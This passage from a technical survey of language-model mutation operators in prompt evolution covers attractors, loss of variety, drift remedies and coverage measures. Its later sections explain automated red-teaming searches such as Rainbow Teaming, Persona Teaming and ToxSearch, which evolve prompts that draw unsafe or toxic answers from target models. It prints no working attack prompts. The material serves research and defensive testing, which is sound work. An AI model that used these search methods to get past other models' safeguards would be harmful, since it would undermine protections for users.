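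For each property, they fitted a straight line that predicts the final value from the initial one:

final value = I + s × initial value

If s is between 0 and 1, repeating the process leads to the value I/(1 − s), called the attractor's position. The attractor's strength is 1 − s. For example, if I is 300 characters and s is 0.25, the position is 400 characters and the strength is 0.75. A text of 800 characters then has a predicted length of 500 after one chain (300 + 0.25 × 800) and 425 after a second.

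Freer instructions produced stronger attractors, with "continue" producing the strongest and "rephrase" the weakest. In prompt evolution, an instruction like "try a different approach" may therefore erase the ancestor's influence faster than a request to reword. Toxicity had stronger attractors than the other properties and quickly fell to almost zero. Texts grew shorter under GPT-3.5 and longer under GPT-4o-mini.

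Attractor strength measures how little a chain's final value depends on its starting value, so a high strength does not imply collapse. If the final lengths were random and unrelated to the initial ones, s would be zero and the strength would be 1, however widely the lengths varied. A straight line can also hide a split, because it gives only one attractor position even when values gather around two, as positivity did with the Llama models.

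One-step tests can mislead about the long run. When taking inspiration from a text, Mistral 7B wrote less toxic text than Llama 3 8B at the first step, but much more toxic text after nine steps. *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the wording of the instruction also matters, since it determined whether repeated rewriting converged towards a stable text or kept exploring.

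### Three hundred mutations without selection

A neutral chain accepts every valid offspring, so only the operator affects how it changes. *Mutation Without Variation* ran such chains for 300 steps on small programs that steer an agent around a grid. It counted both distinct programs and distinct structures, which leave out details such as directions and actions. For example, "If there is a wall ahead, turn left; otherwise move forward" has the same structure as "if there is a hazard on the right, turn right; otherwise do nothing".

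The main test ran 150 chains on the small model Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, one for each combination of 50 wordings of the mutation instruction and three starting programs. In 87% of the chains, fewer than 20 distinct structures appeared, so more than 93% of the mutations in those chains returned to a structure the chain had already visited. The classical alternative, which replaces a random branch of the program with a randomly generated one, visited about 143 structures per chain, so the little language allowed more variety than the model used.

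The researchers then repeated four of the wordings 30 times each from a single starting program. The table gives the average counts.

| Instruction | Distinct programs | Distinct structures |
|---|---|---|
| "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications." | 269 | 140 |
| "Produce a program that has been slightly restructured." | 44 | 16 |
| "Create a program with minor but meaningful modifications." | 52 | 6 |
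| "Generate a program with a small mutation applied." | 52 | 1.7 |

The effects of wording were hard to predict, so the word "exploratory" may not explain the difference. From the smallest starting program, asking for an alternative version "with structural changes" gave 124 programs, while asking for a variant that "introduces a change to the existing structure" gave 28. Single chains also varied. From the same starting program, the exploratory instruction produced 86 structures in the first test but an average of 140 later.

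Counting distinct texts can hide the collapse in variety. Five prompt wordings that asked for small or minor changes each produced only four distinct programs from the smallest starting program. From the largest, each produced between 155 and 241 because a larger program has more details to swap, but these programs had only four to seven distinct structures.

Some of the chains alternated between two programs for dozens of steps, then jumped to a different region and got stuck again. A short test could therefore make a temporary stop look permanent, or end before a later collapse.

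The choice of model mattered too. Among seven models, Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as six programs with a single structure, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning on reached 225 structures. Both models tested with and without reasoning produced more varied programs with it. The ranking is tentative because each combination of model and wording ran only once, from one starting program.

### From programs to prose

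The chains of paraphrases suggest that something similar happens in prose, but the 87% figure does not apply there. The grid language has only three control words and a few conditions and actions, and models have seen far less of it in training than of English. Prose also has no agreed equivalent of a program's structure. "Summarise this email" and "Condense this message" clearly share a form, but a researcher would have to decide whether "What does this email say?" also shares it.

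Programs with few distinct structures can still behave in many different ways. For example, replacing "left" with "right" keeps a program's structure but can send the agent the other way. *Mutation Without Variation* did not run its programs, so it cannot show how much their behaviour varied. It also gave the model only the current program and the rules of the language. A reflective proposer receives new evidence about failures at each step, which might move it out of an attractor.

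### Remedies

The available remedies compare an offspring with different things, which determines what they can catch.

| Remedy | What the offspring is compared with | What it can limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor check | The first ancestor or its requirements | Drift |
| Step judge | The instruction for that step | Faulty mutations |
| Duplicate rejection | All earlier texts | Collapse |
| Fresh generation | Nothing | Both, but it loses the parent's gains |
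| Selection | Other candidates' fitness | Drift that lowers the score |

**Ancestor checks** can use similarity, as *Sem-DPO* (2025) does when it trains a model to improve image prompts and penalises distance from the user's original. For task prompts, a strict limit on distance would also block good changes. *GEPA*'s evolved search prompt grew from one line to most of a page, so it would probably fail such a check. A better test for the office prompt is one-way entailment, where the offspring must entail the ancestor. This allows adding "Include any deadline" but rejects changing "in one sentence" to "briefly". *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (2026) uses a related method. It writes the essential requirements as fixed rules, and prompts that break one either get no fitness or are removed before selection.

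A program can also carry the parent's text forward. *RiOT* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compares the sentences of parent and offspring. It keeps a parent sentence if its similarity to some offspring sentence is at least 0.75, and adds an offspring sentence if its similarity to every parent sentence is below 0.5. Accuracy on GSM8K was 81.2% with this step, compared with 68.8% without it and 60.2% for the starting prompt. The test had only 100 questions, and the repeated runs tested finished prompts instead of repeating the search, so luck may explain part of the gap.

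If a sentence changes moderately, for example to a similarity of 0.6, it falls between the two thresholds, so neither rule keeps it and both the original and the rewrite are lost. When an older embedding model compared the sentences, accuracy fell to 60.2%, no better than at the start.

Drift in behaviour should also be measured against the ancestor. *Learning from Prompt itself* (2026) defines drift as the share of previously solved examples that the new prompt gets wrong, and treats more than 10% as a reason to stop. If a prompt solves 80 examples and its successor solves 82 but fails 10 of those 80, drift is 12.5% even though accuracy has risen. But the formula compares each prompt only with the one before. If each of ten rounds lost 5% of the original examples that were still solved, and none were solved again later, the losses would never trigger the limit, but only about 60% of the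 original examples would still be solved.

**A judge** can check whether the proposer followed its instructions. *A Toolbox for Improving Evolutionary Prompt Search* (Grießhaber, Kimmich and colleagues, 2025) adds one to both versions of *EvoPrompt*. The judge is a language model that reads the instruction and the reply and answers "good" or "bad". After a "bad" answer, the proposer gets up to three retries. If all fail, the program uses the last reply anyway. Across ten tasks, the judge raised scores by an average of 0.34 to 0.97 points, depending on the version and on whether the proposer carried out the operator in separate steps. The larger gains came with separate steps, which are easier to judge one at a time.

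These gains are small, and results on individual tasks ranged from a loss of 0.86 points to a gain of 3.20. The same 8-billion-parameter model wrote and judged the prompts, so a stronger judge might do better. But no judge given only the current step can detect drift, since all four rewrites of the office prompt could pass. Also giving the judge the ancestor's requirements would fix this with little extra computation.

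**Rejecting near-duplicates** works only if the program looks back far enough, so it should compare each offspring with everything the search has produced. Comparing an offspring only with its parent misses a two-step cycle, in which every offspring matches its grandparent. Comparing it with the previous two texts still misses the cycle of three. Rejection also doesn't make the operator produce new structures more often. A chain that finds 20 structures in 300 steps needs 15 mutations per new structure on average, and one that finds 1.7 needs about 176. If the program compares only wording, it will also accept trivial changes such as "e-mail" for "email".

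Fresh generation escapes any cycle because it ignores the current text, but it also discards what the search has learned. Its offspring may still resemble one another, since the proposer receives the same task description each time. A milder option is to return to the ancestor or another early text every few steps. Under the independent-steps arithmetic, expected similarity to the ancestor is 0.86 after three steps and 0.60 after ten. Crossover would then have to restore any good changes made before each return.

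Selection removes drift only if the drift lowers fitness. *SePO* (2026), which evolves the instructions for a prompt-writing model, rejects any offspring that scores below its parent. The best evolved instructions included a warning against overwriting behaviour that already worked. But if the test set for the office prompts contained no greetings, the rule about greetings could disappear unnoticed.

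It is less clear whether selection prevents collapse. Selection could push a search out of an attractor whose texts score badly, but it could also fill the population with copies of one good text unless an archive preserves others. In *KernelFoundry* (2026), which evolves prompts for writing GPU code, some late prompts closely resembled early ones despite selection. This similarity alone does not show that selection failed, because the search may have returned to a good prompt.

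*Mutation Without Variation* recommends running neutral chains before a search to find an instruction that keeps producing new variants. For the office prompts, testing three instructions with four chains of 30 steps each would take 360 calls to the proposer and none to the target. At each step, the practitioner would record whether the text still meets the ancestor's requirements and how far it is from the nearest earlier text. Reading a few chains from start to finish also helps, because a missing sentence limit is easier to spot by reading than with a similarity score.

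## How does the choice of operator change how much of the space is searched?

An operator that keeps producing new wordings may still explore only a small part of the space of possible prompts. How much of the space a search covers depends on which texts its operator can produce in principle, which it produces before the budget runs out, and which of those selection keeps.

The office template can reach only 1,000 prompts, however long the search runs. A language model can reach practically any text, but a search with a finite budget can miss texts that the model rarely writes. If one kind of prompt makes up 0.1% of an operator's offspring, a search that generates 1,000 offspring has a 37% chance of never producing it. If the share is 1%, the chance falls to about 0.004%.

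Selection can then discard variety that the operator produced. If the fifty best-scoring prompts all ask for summaries, a search that keeps the best fifty will keep only summary prompts. An archive prevents this loss, but it cannot add kinds of prompts that the operator never produced. *From Hand-Crafted to LLM-Based Variation Operators in Metaheuristics* (2026) points out that a language model's proposals may be too similar before selection begins. *DEI* (2026) notes that more calls to the same model add only the variety that comes from random sampling.

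### Four measures of coverage

Researchers measure coverage in several ways:

- **Filled cells.** The program sorts texts into a grid of categories, such as the job a prompt sets and the reader it names. Coverage is the share of cells that hold at least one text.
- **Mean pairwise distance.** This is the average distance over all pairs of texts, often calculated as 1 minus embedding similarity.
- **Number of clusters.** An algorithm groups texts that lie close together and counts the groups.
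- **Number of topics.** A person or a classifier labels each text, and the program counts the different labels.

These measures can rank the same two sets in opposite orders. Suppose set A contains three near-copies of a prompt for summarising an email and three near-copies of a request for a soup recipe. Near-copies are 0.05 apart, and each email prompt is 0.8 from each recipe request. Set B contains six prompts that ask for different tasks on an email: summarise it, list the decisions, find the deadlines, draft a reply, translate it, and rate its urgency. Every pair in set B is 0.4 apart.

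| Measure | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Clusters, joining texts less than 0.2 apart | 2 | 6 |
| Topics, labelled by subject | 2 | 1 |
| Filled cells, with one cell per job | 2 | 6 |

Set A has the larger mean distance because nine of its fifteen pairs combine an email prompt with a recipe prompt. It also has more topics, but only because the labels don't account for the job. Set B is clearly better for testing an email assistant.

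A wide spread is also of little use if the texts are poor. *LEVI* (2026), which evolves programs, compared three versions of its archive on two scheduling problems. The version with the largest mean distance on both problems had filled its cells with low-scoring programs.

In a search for failures, a filled cell may contain a prompt that the target model handled well, so *Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) counts filled cells and failing cells separately. On the open model GPT-OSS-20B, the paper's archive-based search filled 36% of the 625 cells and found failures in 146 of them. A method that refines prompts without keeping an archive filled 63% but found failures in only 73.

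Another common measure, the QD-Score (for quality and diversity), adds up the fitness of all filled cells and can hide the same distinction. In tests by Munshi and colleagues, GPT-5 Mini had a QD-Score of 213 with no failing cells, while GPT-OSS-20B had 166 with 146 failing cells. GPT-5 Mini's total was higher because the search filled 452 cells with middling scores.

High coverage doesn't guarantee that the search has found the worst failure. Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, prove that the share of cells covered cannot bound the severity of the worst missed cell, since even a single missed cell may be the worst. They illustrate this with a simulated grid of 576 cells whose severities run from 0 to 1. Each time the search covered a cell, the simulation repaired it. Raising coverage from 55% to 82% left the worst remaining severity at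 0.95, and at 96% coverage it was still 0.62. Coverage also measures variety only across the grid's categories, so two texts in the same cell may have little in common, and a failure that fits none of the categories isn't counted.

### Rainbow Teaming: choosing the category first

The standard archive search, MAP-Elites, picks a random text from the grid, mutates it, and works out which cell the offspring belongs in. It stores the offspring there if the cell is empty or the offspring scores higher than the text already there. Which cells get filled therefore depends on the kinds of changes the operator tends to make.

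Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, choose the cell before the mutation. With a grid of jobs and readers, one round could go as follows:

1. The program draws a parent from the archive, with every stored prompt equally likely. Suppose it draws "Summarise this email in one sentence for a busy manager".
2. It draws a different cell as the goal, favouring cells with low fitness. Suppose the goal is "find deadlines" and "new colleague".
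3. The proposer rewrites the prompt once for each feature. It changes the job and then the reader, which might give "List the deadlines in this email for a new colleague".
4. The program discards the offspring if its wording is too close to the parent's.
5. Otherwise, the target answers the offspring. A judge model compares this answer with the target's answer to the prompt already in the goal cell, and the winner takes the cell.

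The main experiments searched for unsafe answers across a grid of ten risk categories and ten styles of request. A program can favour cells with low fitness F by giving each cell a weight of exp(−F/0.1). (The paper's pseudocode omits the minus sign. That would favour high-fitness cells, but the text describes the opposite aim.) A cell at 0.5 is then about 55 times as likely to be chosen as the goal as a cell at 0.9. This directs the budget towards gaps, but could waste much of it on cells where the target has no weakness to find.

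Naming the goal also counteracts the proposer's tendency to neglect some categories, and the program no longer needs a classifier to sort the offspring. But without a classifier, the program doesn't check whether the offspring match the goal. If the offspring in the example still asked for a summary, the program would file it under "find deadlines" anyway, and the count of filled cells would overstate coverage.

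The filter in the fourth step uses BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for how many word sequences two texts share. At a threshold of 0.6, it discarded about 24% of offspring. Without the filter, the share of archived prompts that succeeded rose from 92% to 99%, but the prompts became much more alike. Self-BLEU, which measures overlap within the whole archive, rose from 0.42 to 0.79. The categories overlap, so small changes to one effective prompt can fill many cells, and a count of filled cells would not show this repetition.

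Two other comparisons kept the archive and changed how the program wrote offspring. In one, the program wrote every prompt from scratch, and in the other, it mutated each prompt only within its own cell. Both versions succeeded less often than the full method, which suggests that a prompt from one category is a useful starting point for another.

A harmless version of the experiment searched for trivia questions that a small model, Llama 2 7B, answered wrongly. For example, the model said the ship in *Moby-Dick* was the USS Enterprise. The archive sorted questions by topic, question word and length. The table shows results, averaged over three runs, for the full method and for writing every question from scratch.

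| Method | Filled cells | Mean fitness | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutating archived questions | 97% | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Writing from scratch | 90% | 0.79 | 0.60 |

Writing from scratch missed mainly short questions. The gap in filled cells understates the difference in useful coverage, because some filled cells held unsuccessful questions. A question was successful, with a fitness of 1, if the small model's answer was worse than a larger model's. If a cell was empty, the program stored unsuccessful questions there as possible parents, with a fitness of 0.1. Assuming that mean fitness covers filled cells only, about 90% of them held a successful question with mutation, compared with 77% without it.

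The selection rule mattered too. When Samvelyan and colleagues replaced the judge's comparisons with a safety classifier's score, success rose when measured by that classifier but fell when measured by GPT-4. Many prompts soon reached the classifier's maximum score, after which the score could no longer be used to identify better ones.

### Mutating through a persona

*Persona Teaming* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) extends RainbowPlus, a successor of Rainbow Teaming, with a mutation in which the proposer rewrites a prompt as a described person would. Writing as a yoga instructor, it might turn the office prompt into "What's the gist of this email? One line, please, my class starts in five minutes."

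The persona can stay fixed or change with the prompt. To change it, a model writes a new persona to suit the current prompt, scores how well the new and old personas fit that prompt, and keeps the higher-scoring one. Each condition in the table produced 2,000 prompts, with GPT-4o as proposer, target and judge. The diversity score is 1 minus Self-BLEU, so a higher score means less repetition.

| Mutation | Success rate | Diversity score |
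|---|---|---|
| RainbowPlus alone | 11% | 0.61 |
| With a fixed expert persona (two tested) | 18%, 28% | 0.49, 0.51 |
| With a fixed everyday persona (two tested) | 13%, 13% | 0.60, 0.54 |
| With generated expert personas | 23% | 0.62 |
| With generated everyday personas | 15% | 0.67 |
| Generated expert personas alone | 16% | 0.63 |
| Generated everyday personas alone | 8% | 0.66 |

Fixed expert personas raised success but made the prompts more repetitive, probably because every offspring drew on the same biography. Generated personas avoided this repetition because they are in effect a mixture of many operators.

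This conclusion also depends on the choice of measure. To measure variety in the changes rather than in the finished texts, Deng and colleagues subtract the embedding of each starting prompt from that of its successful offspring and average the distances between these differences. By this measure, the two fixed everyday personas gave more variety than RainbowPlus alone (1.85 and 1.71, compared with 1.65), although their diversity scores were lower.

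The table doesn't include the number of filled cells or the variation between repeated runs. A gap of two percentage points in success could easily be due to chance, especially because many of the 2,000 prompts share ancestors.

### Training the generator to cover the grid

A search can also change the operator's distribution by training the model that writes the prompts. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, train four small generators on a grid of 14 risk categories and 11 styles of request, or 154 cells. Each generator specialises in some of the styles. The reward for a prompt is the average over the target's answers of

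P(requested category) × P(requested style) × severity

where classifiers estimate each factor between 0 and 1. A prompt with a severity of 0.9 earns 0.73 if both probabilities are 0.9, but only 0.08 if it probably belongs to the wrong category, with a probability of 0.1. The generators also learn from an archive of earlier prompts, which keeps the best few for each cell.

The table shows the share of cells filled on three target models. GFlowNets is a training method that aims to sample prompts in proportion to their reward, without using the categories.

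| Generator | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on examples | 60% | 69% | 73% |
| Fine-tuned with category and style named | 75% | 83% | 82% |
| GFlowNets | 74% | 75% | 80% |
| Full method | 96% | 98% | 98% |

Naming the category and style during fine-tuning raised coverage by 9 to 15 percentage points, before reinforcement learning or an archive was added. This fine-tuning matched or slightly beat GFlowNets on coverage, but GFlowNets had a higher QD-Score on Llama and Gemma and a similar one on Qwen.

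The full method outperformed GFlowNets almost entirely because it filled more cells. The average severity per filled cell (QD-Score divided by the number of filled cells) was 0.69 for the full method and 0.70 for GFlowNets on Llama, 0.62 and 0.67 on Gemma, and 0.86 and 0.82 on Qwen.

Rainbow Teaming filled only 40% to 66% of the cells in the same evaluation, but it started from a weaker set of prompts. Classifiers also decided which cell each prompt belonged in, whereas the original method accepted the proposer's assignment. The full method has another advantage because its reward uses the same categories as the coverage measure. Wang and colleagues had an independent model relabel the styles, and their method kept the highest QD-Score on all three targets, but they did not report coverage under the new labels.

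### Species instead of a grid

A grid needs categories that someone chose in advance. An alternative is to group prompts by similarity as the search goes on and choose parents by group, or species. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (Shelar and Desell, November 2026) compares two measures of similarity and two rules for forming species:

- **Embedding dissimilarity** is half of 1 minus the cosine similarity.
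- **Entailment dissimilarity** is 1 minus the average probability, according to a classifier, that each prompt entails the other.
- **Leader-based grouping** admits a prompt to a species if it is close enough to the fittest member.
- **Density clustering** links prompts that lie close together, provided they have enough neighbours, and puts every chain of linked prompts in one species.

These give four configurations, and a fifth without species was the baseline. Each had ten runs of 2,000 evaluations. All five used the same 50 starting prompts and the same mutation and crossover operators. Fitness was a moderation model's score for the target's answer, lowered by 15% for refusals. The table gives medians over the ten runs.

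| Similarity | Grouping | Mean fitness of the top 50 | Species | Share in the largest species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.60 | – | – |
| Embedding | Leader | 0.69 | 89 | 4% |
| Embedding | Density | 0.80 | 55 | 21% |
| Entailment | Leader | 0.63 | 60.5 | 7% |
| Entailment | Density | 0.80 | 2 | 99.5% |

The two density configurations reached the same median fitness with very different populations. With embeddings, the prompts scoring above 0.9 included 21 species with 20 different topic labels. With entailment, the same range contained 70 prompts outside any species, which covered only seven topics, and 34 of them came from a single starting prompt. Counts of species and of single prompts are not strictly comparable, but the high-scoring prompts were clearly more concentrated with entailment.

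The fitness advantage of density clustering over leader-based grouping is less certain. The estimated difference was 0.050 with embeddings (95% interval −0.113 to 0.215) and 0.156 with entailment (−0.004 to 0.315). These estimates are not the gaps between the medians in the table. Both intervals include zero, so ten runs were too few to establish which grouping finds fitter prompts.

The mean distance among the top 50 prompts fell in every configuration as fitness rose, and neither grouping rule consistently slowed this loss of variety. Having 89 species did not help, because the best prompts can still come from only a few of them.

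### Why entailment joined unrelated topics

Density clustering can put unrelated prompts in the same species if a chain of similar prompts connects them. For example, "Summarise this email" is close to "What does this email say?", which is close to "What does this sign say?", which is close to "Translate this sign".

Shelar and Desell had already tested the groupings on 3,139 prompts from earlier runs. With density clustering, embeddings produced 167 species, and 1.7% of their members were off topic. Entailment produced 10 species, and 80.6% of their members were off topic. The largest of these 10 held 96% of all grouped prompts. With leader-based grouping, 0.14% of members were off topic for embeddings and 6.6% for entailment.

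Entailment put most of the grouped prompts into one species because some of its links crossed between topics, not simply because it was a looser test. At the chosen threshold, it linked about 13,000 pairs of prompts, while embeddings linked about 24,000. Loosening entailment's threshold to make the numbers of links similar still left 96% of the grouped prompts in the largest species.

Under density clustering, a single false link can merge two topics. Two topics with 100 prompts each have 10,000 pairs between them, so a classifier that wrongly links one such pair in a thousand will create about ten false links. Under leader-based grouping, a false link misplaces only one prompt.

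Entailment scores can also be badly inconsistent. In 120,000 checks of the triangle inequality, entailment dissimilarity failed 402 times, once by 0.85, while embedding dissimilarity failed eight times, never by more than 0.009. In the 0.85 failure, two prompts were both very close to a third but almost unrelated to each other, which is the pattern required for the third to bridge two topics. One likely reason for the inconsistency is that classifiers learn entailment from statements, whereas prompts are mostly questions and instructions.

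### How much is due to the operator and how much to the archive?

The operators and the rules for keeping offspring can each change the variety of a search while the other stays fixed. Removing Rainbow Teaming's similarity filter changed which offspring could enter the archive, and overlap in wording nearly doubled. The species experiment used the same operators throughout, but the spread over topics still changed greatly. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* tested its parts in sequence on smaller targets. Adding an archive to the four generators improved coverage, and training them on named categories improved it further.

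Other comparisons change both at once. *EliteReplay* (2026) searches for varied solutions to database questions. Eight rounds of targeted mutation raised the number of filled cells from 1,132 to 2,708. When targeted mutation and independent sampling were each given 72,000 attempts, two solutions to the same question used different strategies 66.2% of the time with targeted mutation and 45.5% with independent sampling. The difference therefore did not come from extra attempts, but the comparison does not show how much the mutation instructions contributed.

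The species experiment also does not isolate the cause of its results. Leader-based grouping retires members that exceed a species' capacity or drift too far from the leader, while density clustering keeps every prompt. With entailment and density clustering, parents came almost entirely from one huge species and the pool of ungrouped prompts, so separation into species is unlikely to explain the high fitness. Shelar and Desell propose repeating the comparison with the same rules for survival, capacity and parent selection, changing only how prompts join a species.

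To separate operator from archive, an experiment should combine two operators with two retention rules and record every offspring before selection. With a grid of 100 cells, the results might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Operator | Retention | Cells reached | Cells kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Reword this prompt" | Best 100 overall | 22 | 8 |
| "Reword this prompt" | Archive | 24 | 24 |
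| "Rewrite for this category" | Best 100 overall | 85 | 15 |
| "Rewrite for this category" | Archive | 90 | 90 |

Here, the archive alone adds 16 kept cells and the directed operator alone adds 7, but together they add 82, so most of the gain comes from their interaction. As the third column shows, rewording rarely reaches new categories, so the archive has little to preserve. The directed operator reaches most of them but loses them again without an archive.

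In this experiment, the directed operator should draw its categories uniformly at random. If it favoured weak cells, as Rainbow Teaming does, it would use information from the archive, and the experiment could no longer separate the two effects. A further condition could add that bias to measure what it contributes.

All four conditions should use the same proposer model, because replacing the model can change several traits at once, as *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* warns. They also need the same starting prompts and budget, and enough runs to show how much results vary from run to run. The researchers should measure coverage with a second set of categories that neither the operator nor the archive uses. Otherwise, the directed operator could score well just by following its labels.

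## Which model weaknesses does each kind of operator find?

A search for failures can cover many topics and still find only one weakness, such as trouble with misspelled words. One hypothesis is that each kind of edit exposes a particular weakness.

| Edit | Expected weakness | Office prompt after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Characters | Sensitivity to spelling | Summarise this emial in one sentence for a busy manager |
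| Single word | Reliance on particular words | Condense this email in one sentence for a busy manager |
| Paraphrase | Inconsistency across wordings | Give a busy manager the main point of this email in one sentence |
| Style or context | Reliance on framing | You are an experienced secretary. Summarise this email in one sentence for a busy manager |

If each kind of edit exposes a different weakness, models should differ in which edits harm them most. If the same models did badly on every edit, the edits would all be measuring the same general weakness. The failures should also have the expected cause. For example, when a misspelling leads to a bad summary, it should be because the model misread the word.

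### Levels of change compared

An early benchmark, *PromptRobust* (2023), altered the instructions for 13 datasets and measured the relative drop in score, so a fall from 80% to 60% counts as a 25% loss. The average loss was 31% and 33% for two word-swap methods, 17% and 21% for two character methods, and 22% for prompts translated into English from six other languages. Appending irrelevant text caused a loss of only 11% or 12%. *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code* (2025) found a similar order for CodeGen 2B, a small code-writing model, whose scores dropped by 24% with word edits, 12% with character edits and 5% with sentence edits.

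The averages in *PromptRobust* combine results that differ widely across datasets and models. On three of the 13 datasets, the translated prompts did more damage than either word-swap method. Appended text hurt Vicuna and Llama 2 but hardly affected T5-large and ChatGPT, which fits the idea that different edits find different weaknesses.

However, the comparison is not a fair test of the edits themselves, because the word and character methods look for damaging edits by trying them on the target, whereas the translated prompts came from a fixed list. Some of the advantage of word swaps may be due to the search.

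*Brittlebench* makes each change once without searching for the worst version. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy four models lost, averaged over six multiple-choice tests. A negative number means accuracy rose.

| Change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Qwen3 32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 4.28 | 9.32 | 7.54 | 9.32 |
| Runs of extra spaces | 6.49 | 4.50 | 1.47 | 9.42 |
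| Paraphrase, words only | 0.08 | 4.83 | 0.45 | −2.73 |
| Paraphrase, sentence structure only | 0.38 | 5.66 | 0.49 | −1.78 |
| Added persona | 0.96 | 4.01 | 0.35 | 14.78 |
| Quotation marks around the prompt | 1.87 | 0.77 | 4.64 | 21.61 |

The models clearly have different weaknesses. Of the four, only GPT-5 lost much accuracy on paraphrases, and Llama 3.1 8B was by far the most sensitive to an added persona. A single general fragility would not produce this pattern. But the largest loss in the table came from adding five quotation marks to each end of the prompt, which fits none of the four expected weaknesses.

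Some of the smaller differences may be noise, since each model answered each altered question only once. When the researchers resampled the six tests, the 95% interval for GPT-5's worst paraphrase loss ran from 0.69 to 12.35 points. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning.

The perturbations in these rows also differ in strength. The typing-error setting gives each word a 50% chance of errors, far more than most people make. The more realistic errors in *perturber* lower the score by only 2.30 points. Typing errors may therefore look worse than paraphrases partly because they were applied more heavily.

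Replacing words hurt models the most in *PromptRobust* but did little harm in *Brittlebench*, except to GPT-5. The word-swap methods in *PromptRobust* searched for harmful replacements and often distorted the meaning, while raters gave about 98% of the paraphrases in *Brittlebench* one of the top two scores for quality. The models tested in the two papers are also several years apart. These results don't show that word swaps in general find more failures than other edits.

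Paraphrases can expose inconsistency even if they lower average accuracy only slightly. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), 29 of 34 models had a score on the original MMLU questions that fell outside the spread of their scores on paraphrased versions. MMLU is public, so the scores may differ because the original wording was in the models' training data. In that case, the paraphrases would measure familiarity with the test as well as inconsistency across wordings.

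### A lower score does not identify the weakness

Word and spacing changes reduced Qwen3 32B's score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 37.20% to 0.92%. The models copied the broken spelling into their programs, writing "numbe r" for "number", so the code could not run even when its logic was right. The changes exposed a tendency to copy, which can't be distinguished from a failure to read the instructions by the score alone.

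Changes can also interact. Applying two in sequence lowered Qwen3 8B's accuracy on MMLU by up to about 45%, far more than single changes did, and reversing their order could change the result. A list that matches each change to one weakness would miss such failures.

Some apparent failures are false alarms. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) reports that individual relations failed up to 80% of the time in the metamorphic tests by Cho and colleagues. But *LLMORPH* reports that the share of false alarms in the hand-checked sample ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and task.

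An operator's failure rate includes failures caused by damaged questions and errors in comparing answers, as well as the target model's own mistakes. The tests treated two free-form answers as equivalent if their embedding similarity exceeded 0.8, so a different threshold would give different rates. The rates also depend on which model writes the edits. Hermes 2 wrote the more complex ones and was also one of the three models tested, so it may have been tested on questions in a familiar style.

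### Twelve operators in one search

ToxSearch, by Shelar and Desell, compares more operators than these benchmarks do and runs them inside an evolutionary search. Llama 3.1 8B was both proposer and target. All ten runs started from the same 100 questions and lasted 50 generations. Fitness was the toxicity of the target's answer, scored from 0 to 1 by Perspective API, an automatic moderation service.

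An offspring counted as elite if its score was within 30% of the best so far. Invalid offspring were refusals by the proposer, outputs that were not questions, and failures to follow the instruction. The fourth column gives the elite rate after removing invalid and duplicate offspring.

| Operator | Elite | Invalid | Elite among usable offspring | Mean score change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on the best prompts | 8.28% | 43.98% | 14.95% | −0.18 |
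| Antonym swap | 6.29% | 4.79% | 6.76% | −0.06 |
| Synonym swap | 5.89% | 12.59% | 6.95% | −0.06 |
| Masked-word replacement | 5.55% | 27.95% | 8.34% | −0.06 |
| Negation | 4.45% | 18.38% | 5.67% | −0.07 |
| Back-translation | 4.35% | 20.08% | 5.52% | −0.08 |
| Added concept | 4.08% | 39.33% | 6.74% | −0.06 |
| Typing errors | 3.02% | 53.62% | 6.41% | −0.07 |
| Paraphrase | 3.01% | 40.23% | 5.13% | −0.07 |
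| Change of style | 2.47% | 40.56% | 4.13% | −0.07 |
| Fusion of two prompts | 2.06% | 55.68% | 4.60% | −0.06 |
| Pairing of similar sentences | 1.99% | 0.00% | 8.69% | −0.06 |

Shelar and Desell favour the word-level edits, negation and back-translation because they give a steady yield with few invalid offspring. Yet conditioning on the best prompts had the highest elite rate, even though 44% of its outputs were invalid. Shelar and Desell describe this operator as high-variance, but the standard deviation of its score changes was 0.11, slightly below the 0.12 for word swaps. They also count it as an advantage of word edits that many of the offspring joined the population without being elite, but they mark a lower rate of such offspring as better in their own table.

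The ranking by elite rate is uncertain. Only one of the 66 pairs of operators differed significantly after correction for the number of comparisons. Masked-word replacement beat sentence pairing (p = 0.000751, just below the threshold of 0.000758). Ten runs are few for such a strict test, so real differences may have gone undetected.

By contrast, 34 pairs differed significantly in their rate of invalid offspring. The experiment therefore gives much better evidence about which instructions the proposer carries out than about which edits find weaknesses in the target. It also reduces every answer to one toxicity score, so it cannot distinguish the target's sensitivity to spelling from its reliance on framing.

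### Refusals by the proposer

The typing-error results show how much the proposer can distort a comparison between operators. Llama's attempts to add typing errors were invalid 54% of the time, which put this operator well below the synonym and antonym swaps. Among usable offspring, its elite rate was almost the same as theirs (6.41%, compared with 6.95% and 6.76%). Ordinary robustness tests add typing errors with a simple program that never refuses. The invalid rate therefore reflects how Llama behaves as a proposer, not how well it reads misspelled words.

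Counting only usable offspring does not fully solve the problem, because refusals are not random. A proposer may refuse to rewrite the most extreme parents but rewrite the milder ones, which would lower the operator's elite rate even among usable offspring.

Duplicates mislead in the opposite way. Sentence pairing produced no invalid offspring under the paper's definition, but its two elite rates imply that about 77% of its outputs were duplicates (1.99/8.69 ≈ 23% usable). Its high elite rate among usable offspring is therefore based on less than a quarter of its outputs.

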